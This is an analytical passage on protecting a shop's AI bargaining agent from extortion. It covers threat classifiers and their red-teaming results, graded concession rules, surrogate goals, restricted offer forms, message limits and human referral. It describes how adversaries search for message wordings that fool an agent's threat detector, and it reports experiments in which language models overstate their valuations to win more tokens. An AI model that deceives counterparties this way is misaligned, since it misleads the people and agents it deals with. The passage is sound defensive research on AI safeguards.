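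*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) tested the next version for over 1,700 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In normal use, it refused 0.05% of requests.

These results are considerably better than the record of defences for image classifiers would suggest. They show that a classifier can become much harder to fool while raising fewer false alarms. If the shop's agent turned away one honest offer in 2,000 and received 100 a year, each worth $200, the shop would lose about $10 a year.

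The search cost would also protect a single shop. If testers charged $50 an hour, 1,700 hours would cost $85,000, and that search did not succeed. An extortionist who succeeded at the same cost would have to collect $100 from each of 850 shops to cover the search. With 10,000 shops running the same agent, the search would cost $8.50 per shop, and extortion would be profitable if more than about 24% of them gave in. AI testers could make the search much cheaper.

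An extortionist also has an easier goal than the testers had. It needs one message that gets one kind of payment, whereas in the 2026 tests an attack that got answers to seven of the eight questions still counted as a failure. The 0.05% refusal rate is for all normal traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. Honest offers resemble threats much more closely than normal traffic resembles weapons requests, since offers and threats both tie a consequence to a payment. A threat classifier would therefore probably refuse more than 0.05% of honest offers.

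The biggest difference is in the information the classifier needs. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a classifier can detect them from the text. The text of an offer to stop fifty false reviews doesn't show who wrote the reviews, so even a threat classifier as robust as Anthropic's would need another source for that information.

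## Designs that rely less on recognizing threats

An agent that can't find out who wrote the false reviews will sometimes get the answer wrong, however carefully it reads. Its owner can try to limit the harm from wrong answers. For example, the agent could accept bad terms only some of the time, or care about a harmless loss so that extortionists threaten that instead. The owner could also give strangers fewer chances to find the agent's mistakes. These designs rely less on the agent's concept of a threat, but they give a counterparty that searches for weaknesses other things to attack.

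### Accepting bad terms some of the time

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky looked for a way to deal with people who sincerely have a different idea of fairness, without rewarding people who only pretend to. In his example, two players get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose the other player will only agree to a deal that gives you 9 and them 14. Refusing leaves you both with 8, but if you accept, everyone who can predict you will propose the same deal.

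Yudkowsky's rule is to accept unfair terms only if the other side also gets less than it would have from fair terms. If fair terms would have given the other side 12, you can accept a deal worth 10 to you and 11 to them. You lose more than they do, but they gain nothing by exaggerating what they think they deserve.

A later version of the rule gets the same effect by having the target accept unfair offers only some of the time, at random. Suppose a counterparty proposes how to split $10, and neither side gets anything if the target refuses. The target thinks $5 each is fair, but the counterparty offers $4 and keeps $6. If the target accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the counterparty averages slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, so it would have done better to offer $5. In general, the probability of accepting an unfair offer has to stay below the counterparty's fair share divided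 by the amount it is trying to keep.

| Offer to target | Counterparty keeps | Acceptance rate stays below | Counterparty's average stays below | Target's average stays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $1 | $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

A target that refused everything under $5 would get nothing from any of these offers. Because its cutoff is sharp, a small error about what is fair could also turn a refusal into an acceptance. With the graded rule, if the target wrongly thinks that $4.90 is fair, the upper limit on its probability of accepting $4 rises only from 83% to 85%.

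*Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the 2013 rule for any number of players. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome from the overlap of all their fair sets, such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for every player. The overlap could be empty if players could pick any fair set, so the proof requires that each player always has some response it considers fair, whatever the others do, and that these responses don't jump when the others change their behaviour slightly.

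In one of its examples, two players would get 1 point each by cooperating fully, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. Each also insists that for every point it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 points short of 0.8. The best outcome that both accept gives each player u points, where u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. They still get about three quarters of what full cooperation would have given them, even though their ideas of fairness are selfish and incompatible.

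Yudkowsky's original rule excludes giving in to blackmail, but the random version also works for threats. Without the threat, the counterparty would have gained nothing, so the agent gives in as often as it can while keeping the counterparty's average gain below zero. This is the deterrence inequality again, but here the owner deliberately chooses the concession rate. For the false reviews, the rate has to stay below one in six. If carrying out a threat cost the counterparty $900 instead of $20, the agent could give in almost nine times in ten. If the counterparty made the threat anyway, the shop would then lose about $144 on average, compared with $500 if the agent always refused.

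### Getting the agent to misjudge what is fair

The graded rule still has a sharp boundary between threats and offers, though not between good and bad prices. The supposed reputation firm, for example, wrote that it would stop fifty false reviews for $100. If the firm is honest and spends $20 to save the shop $500 of damage, an equal split of the $480 gain would make the fair price $260, so the agent should always accept $100. If the firm wrote the reviews itself, the agent should pay with a probability below one in six.

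An agent that thinks both are equally likely might average the two rates and pay 58% of the time. An extortionist who posts the reviews after each refusal, at a cost of $20, would then make $50 per letter. To deter the extortionist, the agent would have to pay less than one time in six when it got such a letter, so it would also turn away the honest firm more than five times in six.

The counterparty can also lie about its costs. In the $10 split, suppose it claims to have spent $2 on arranging the deal. If the agent believes this, it thinks there is $8 to share, considers it fair for the counterparty to keep $6, and accepts $4 every time. An extortionist can gain by exaggerating the cost of carrying out its threat. If it convinces the agent that posting the reviews would cost $400, the agent will think it safe to give in almost 80% of the time. With a real cost of $20, the extortionist would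 make about $76 per threat.

Current models do lie about how much they value things. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of models divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. If both honestly say 50, each gets 50 tokens, but if one says 150 instead, it gets 75. When the reasoning models other than Claude Opus 4.7 overstated their valuation by more than 10%, they did so by more than 200 points at least 76% of the time.

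An agent can also misjudge fairness without being told anything false. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers largely determined what language-model agents finally agreed to, even though the agents could accurately work out what the other side wanted. A counterparty could therefore open with an extreme demand to shift the agent's idea of a fair price. The shop could partly avoid this by having its agent estimate a fair price before seeing the offer, at least for things the shop buys regularly.

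The rule also depends on a refusal being final. If the counterparty can keep offering $4 until the agent accepts, it always ends up with $6. If the agent refuses any further unfair offers after the first but will still accept a fair one, the counterparty can open with $4, offer $5 if that fails, and average $5.83. It gets the same average if it can take the $4 offer to a second shop with the same rule after the first one refuses. Yudkowsky warned that the rule has to take the other side's alternatives into account, because a worse deal doesn't punish a counterparty that can go to another shop.

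But if refusals are final, an honest seller can't return with a lower price after finding no other buyer. The agent also has to refuse low offers often enough to make up for shops that always accept them. If one shop in ten always accepts $4 and the others accept it 82% of the time, a counterparty that can't tell them apart averages $5.03 and should keep offering $4. If the others accept 80% of the time, its average drops to $4.92 and it should stop.

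### Giving extortionists something harmless to threaten

A *surrogate goal* is something harmless that an agent treats as seriously as a real loss, so that extortionists will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann published the first account in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017). In Baumann's example, a woman who fears death threats comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she refuses a demand and the extortionist carries out the threat, the extortionist creates a sphere instead of killing her.

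The shop's owner could make the agent care as much about the extortionist burning $20 of its own money as about it spending $20 to post false reviews. The extortionist would then write "pay $100 or I burn $20". Suppose the agent gives in to 20% of threats of either kind. The extortionist still makes $4 per threat on average, but the shop's average loss falls from $420 to $20, because the shop loses nothing when its agent refuses.

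The shop still pays as often as before, and the design does not discourage threats. It is more like insurance for an agent that gives in slightly too often, or that faces extortionists who overestimate how often it gives in.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested this idea in experiments with threats to burn money. The agent also had to avoid becoming more likely to give in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pizzas. They compared four methods: a plain instruction, fine-tuning, the three-step procedure (detect the threat, translate it into a normal one, respond), and the same procedure with a model fine-tuned for the translation.

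Each of the three steps starts in a fresh context, because a model may be less likely to give in if its context includes the fact that only money will burn. If the first two steps worked perfectly, the agent would always treat both kinds of threat alike.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour slightly better than the three steps, but the three steps had the fewest side effects. With the plain instruction, Claude 3 Opus scored much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 did as well as before. Fine-tuning and the three steps had little or no effect on these scores. The three steps worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results.

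All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may handle the steps better. Before testing, the researchers also had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats. An agent that gives in to anything phrased as a threat doesn't need a surrogate goal to make it care about burning money, but it will also pay to prevent harmless things, such as pizzas.

### What detection mistakes cost with a surrogate goal

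The extortionist wants the agent to notice a threat to burn money, because an agent that misses it won't pay. A searching counterparty therefore has no reason to hide this kind of threat from the detector, and will even look for wordings that the detector recognizes reliably. These are the costs of different mistakes for the shop, if the agent gives in to 20% of the threats it recognizes:

| What happens | Shop's average loss |
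|---|---|
| Agent recognizes a threat to burn $20 | $20 |
| Agent misses it, and the money burns | $0 |
| Agent misses so many that extortionists return to false reviews | $420 |
| Agent takes a fake burning for a real one | $20 |
| Agent takes disguised extortion for an offer and pays | $100 |

Missing a threat to burn money does the shop no immediate harm, but it makes such threats less useful to the extortionist. If the detector misses 5% of them, the agent has to give in to just over 21% of those it recognizes so that threatening to burn money stays as attractive as threatening to post reviews. If it gives in less often, an extortionist who knows the rates will go back to threatening reviews.

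Fake burnings are a more obvious target for a search. An extortionist could send a video of burning photocopies, or burn damaged notes it was going to destroy anyway. This costs it nothing, so it makes $20 per message on average and can send as many as it likes. The extortionist could also bluff about false reviews, but the shop can check whether reviews appear, while the shop may never find out whether the burned money was real.

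In the table's last row, the surrogate goal has no effect. If an extortionist has found a disguise that gets $100 from the agent every time, it has no reason to make an open threat, against reviews or anything else, that works one time in five. Surrogate goals therefore help with open threats that the agent recognizes and refuses, but not with threats it fails to recognize. They also don't prevent implicit extortion, in which the counterparty makes no threat that it could redirect to the surrogate goal.

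False alarms depend on when the surrogate goal is active. Someone who always cares about platinum spheres of one exact size will rarely act oddly because of it. Burning money is more common, and Oesterheld and colleagues mention the risk that an agent that cares about burned money would campaign against art installations that burn banknotes. Baumann suggested a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade again, which Baumann thought quite difficult.

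The extortionist also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. In a follow-up essay, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann pointed out that people usually judge what others value by how they act. An agent that never spends money on preventing platinum spheres gives no sign of caring about them, but any money it does spend comes from its owner. A developer might solve this problem by letting outsiders inspect or simulate the agent, but a counterparty with a copy can also use it to search for ways to disguise a threat.

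The other obstacle in the essay is private information. An extortionist with old reviewer accounts may be able to post the reviews for $2. It will prefer that to burning $20, and the agent can't know this. The agent can make threats to burn money more attractive by giving in to them more often, but then it also pays more often.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested no opponent that searched for any of these weaknesses. They suggest that future work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat, which would be closer to what the owner needs to know. The agent in their scenarios could only give in or refuse. A real shop might respond to false reviews by asking happy customers to write honest ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

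### Agreeing on less harm without agreeing on a price

Graded concession needs an estimate of what is fair, while surrogate goals don't. Surrogate goals belong to a family of changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with, according to DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the 2026 research plan of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems. The extortionist demands the same $100 and succeeds just as often, and only the damage from a refusal changes, so the two sides never have to agree on whether the extortionist deserves anything.

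The agenda's technical condition, *concession equivalence*, requires the agent to be as likely to give in to a threat to burn money as to an equally believable real threat that would cost the extortionist slightly more to carry out. For example, a shop's agent might treat a threat to burn $20 like a threat to post reviews that would cost $20.10. The extortionist then has a small reason to prefer burning money, and the shop gives up almost nothing. The agenda allows a larger difference in cost if extortionists aren't quite sure that the agent will follow this rule.

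Both sides may have reasons not to take part even when doing so would make them better off. Once refusals do no damage, the owner may be tempted to make the agent more stubborn. Suppose the agent gives in to 20% of threats to post reviews but only 10% of threats to burn money. An extortionist would lose $8 on average by threatening to burn money and gain $4 by threatening to post reviews, so it would keep threatening to post reviews. The owner therefore has to convince extortionists that the agent is no more stubborn than it would otherwise have been.

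DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition and leaves open which one is needed. The weaker version requires that the agent's demands not depend on whether the other side takes part. The stronger version also requires that they match what the agent would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60% of some resource, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets only the weaker version.

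Existing proofs that agents will choose such arrangements also rest on assumptions that may not hold in practice. They assume that both sides commit independently, but a real extortionist might announce its commitment first to influence the agent. They also assume each side expects that parties who refuse to take part won't bargain harder against those who do. Finally, each side must be able to check exactly what the other would have done in different circumstances, which is hard with a language model. The agenda discusses whether it might be enough for the counterparty to verify that the agent has a surrogate goal and full authority to decide.

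Surrogate goals arguably work only if the agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If the owner sets the agent's demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless, the owner has less reason to keep those demands moderate. The two sides could also disagree about which harmless substitute to use and end up bargaining over that.

### Restricting what a counterparty can write

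A searching counterparty needs room to vary its messages. The shop could accept proposals only on a form with fields for the service, the price and the delivery date, leaving no place to mention angry reviewers. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a similar format for bargaining between agents. An agent can make an offer, accept one, or reject one and leave. It can't move the deadline, and it must state a reason if it makes two concessions in a row.

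Structured offers also make clear what someone has agreed to. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) notes that free text often doesn't show whether a price is a binding offer. Its agents bargain through structured commands, but one command sends an ordinary message, so a counterparty could still use the same disguises.

Removing messages altogether loses some deals. Until May 2016, people haggling on eBay's German site could exchange only prices. eBay then let website users, but not mobile app users, attach a message of up to 250 characters to an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups in 3.3 million negotiations. Messaging made those who used it 8 percentage points more likely to reach a deal, which cut their failed negotiations by 14%. Only about 6% of negotiations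 on the website included a message, so the effect on the whole market was much smaller.

Language models seem to lose less when they can exchange only numbers. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents in this way, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the two sides' combined profit fell from 95.4% to 92.8% of what was possible. The agents already knew each other's costs and the range of likely demand, so they had less to explain than an advertiser writing to a shop for the first time.

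The extortionist can still lie on a form. If the shop adds the question "Did you or anyone connected with you cause the problem you are offering to solve?", the supposed reputation firm will answer no. But that answer is a definite statement, so a marketplace could keep a deposit if it later turned out to be false. In the token-splitting experiment by Zaman and colleagues, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying when the penalty was larger than anything a lie could gain. The penalty made hardly any difference to Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning. However, the experiment's program had every true valuation, while a marketplace would have to find out who wrote the reviews.

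A form also can't stop implicit extortion. The more the shop restricts what people can write, the more an extortionist gains from acting instead.

### Limiting attempts

A limit of five messages per sender gives a counterparty few attempts to find a message that works on the agent, but only if it can't easily get new accounts. With twenty accounts, it has a hundred attempts. The limit also does little if the counterparty can practise on a copy of the agent, where its attempts aren't counted.

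Limiting negotiations to about six rounds would probably have little effect on honest bargaining, but a limit of two would probably end some useful negotiations too early. In the eBay data, negotiations averaged about 1.9 offers, and none had more than six. Liang and Xu's agents took about three rounds on average. The strongest models averaged 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9% of the possible profit, while the weakest averaged 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. Liang and Xu recommend limits on rounds and rules for handing on stalled negotiations, but they didn't test either.

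A small charge per message would work even against someone with many accounts. If one disguise in a thousand succeeds and each message costs $1, the counterparty spends $1,000 on average to find one that gets $100 from the shop. That loses money against one shop, but makes money if the same disguise then works on hundreds of others. Honest advertisers would pay the charge too, and those with the least to gain from each message would stop writing first.

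### Changing the judge

The shop could also use several different models and pick one at random to read each message. Suppose it has ten, and a certain disguise always fools one of them and never the others. The disguise then works 10% of the time, which is below the one-in-six limit, so an extortionist who pays $20 to carry out each failed threat loses money. If it fools two of the ten, it works 20% of the time and makes a small profit. The benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. An odd string of words may fool only one of them, but a capable counterparty could presumably adapt a story about angry reviewers to fool several.

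Requiring several judges to agree is stricter. If each of three judges independently rejects 2% of honest offers, the shop loses almost 6% of them. Picking one judge at random avoids this, but it makes the outcome of honest bargaining less predictable. Liang and Xu found that when top models from different developers bargained, swapping which one bought and which one sold changed the division of the profit by 7 to 18 percentage points. An advertiser could get noticeably different terms for the same proposal depending on which model read it. The shop could reduce this variation by having one model set the price and using the others only to look for threats.

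Frequent updates to the judge can limit how long a disguise remains useful. If an extortionist spends $5,000 finding a disguise that gets $100 from every shop with the same agent, it needs fifty payments to recover the cost. An update that makes the disguise useless after forty payments leaves the extortionist $1,000 short. The developer can update the judge by adversarial training on new disguises. Replacing the model might also work, as long as the new one doesn't share the weakness.

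Honest senders also need time to learn what works, and updates to the agent can make them start again. On eBay, the benefit of messages grew over the first four weeks. Backus and colleagues found that sellers' messages became more alike with experience, and that messages similar to those of experienced sellers were more likely to succeed. If the shop's agent changed every week, honest advertisers might never learn what evidence it required. The owner could publish a list of the required evidence and keep it unchanged through updates, but extortionists would read it too.

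### Passing doubtful cases to the owner

When the agent is unsure, it could refer the decision to a person. Companies that use AI in purchasing often have approval rules and human sign-off, but Liang and Xu left these out to see how the models bargained by themselves, so their results don't show how many bad deals a person would have caught. In the study of open threats, people often disagreed with each other, so a person who only rereads the message may not do much better than the agent.

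A person can help more by finding information that isn't in the message. The owner could ask the review site when the reviewers opened their accounts, or ask other shops whether they got the same letter. But this takes time, and some offers expire quickly. Offers on eBay, for example, expire after 48 hours. An honest firm with a deadline may go elsewhere before the owner has an answer.

The agent's confidence is a poor basis for choosing which messages to refer to the owner, because a counterparty searching for a way past the agent would try to write threats that the agent confidently judges harmless. The owner could instead have the agent refer every proposal from a stranger that mentions harm to the shop, whatever explanation comes with it. The agent would still have to recognize a mention of harm, but not work out who is responsible for it. A counterparty could respond by sending hundreds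 of such messages until the owner stopped reading them carefully.

Referral could also undo the agent's reputation for refusing. An agent can follow a fixed rule about how often to pay, but a worried owner choosing between losing $100 and losing $500 may well pay. An extortionist who knows this will try to reach the owner, and may send an open threat for that purpose. The owner can reduce the risk by judging only who is behind the reviews and letting the rule determine whether to pay, but that would be hard to stick to on the day before fifty false reviews are due to appear.
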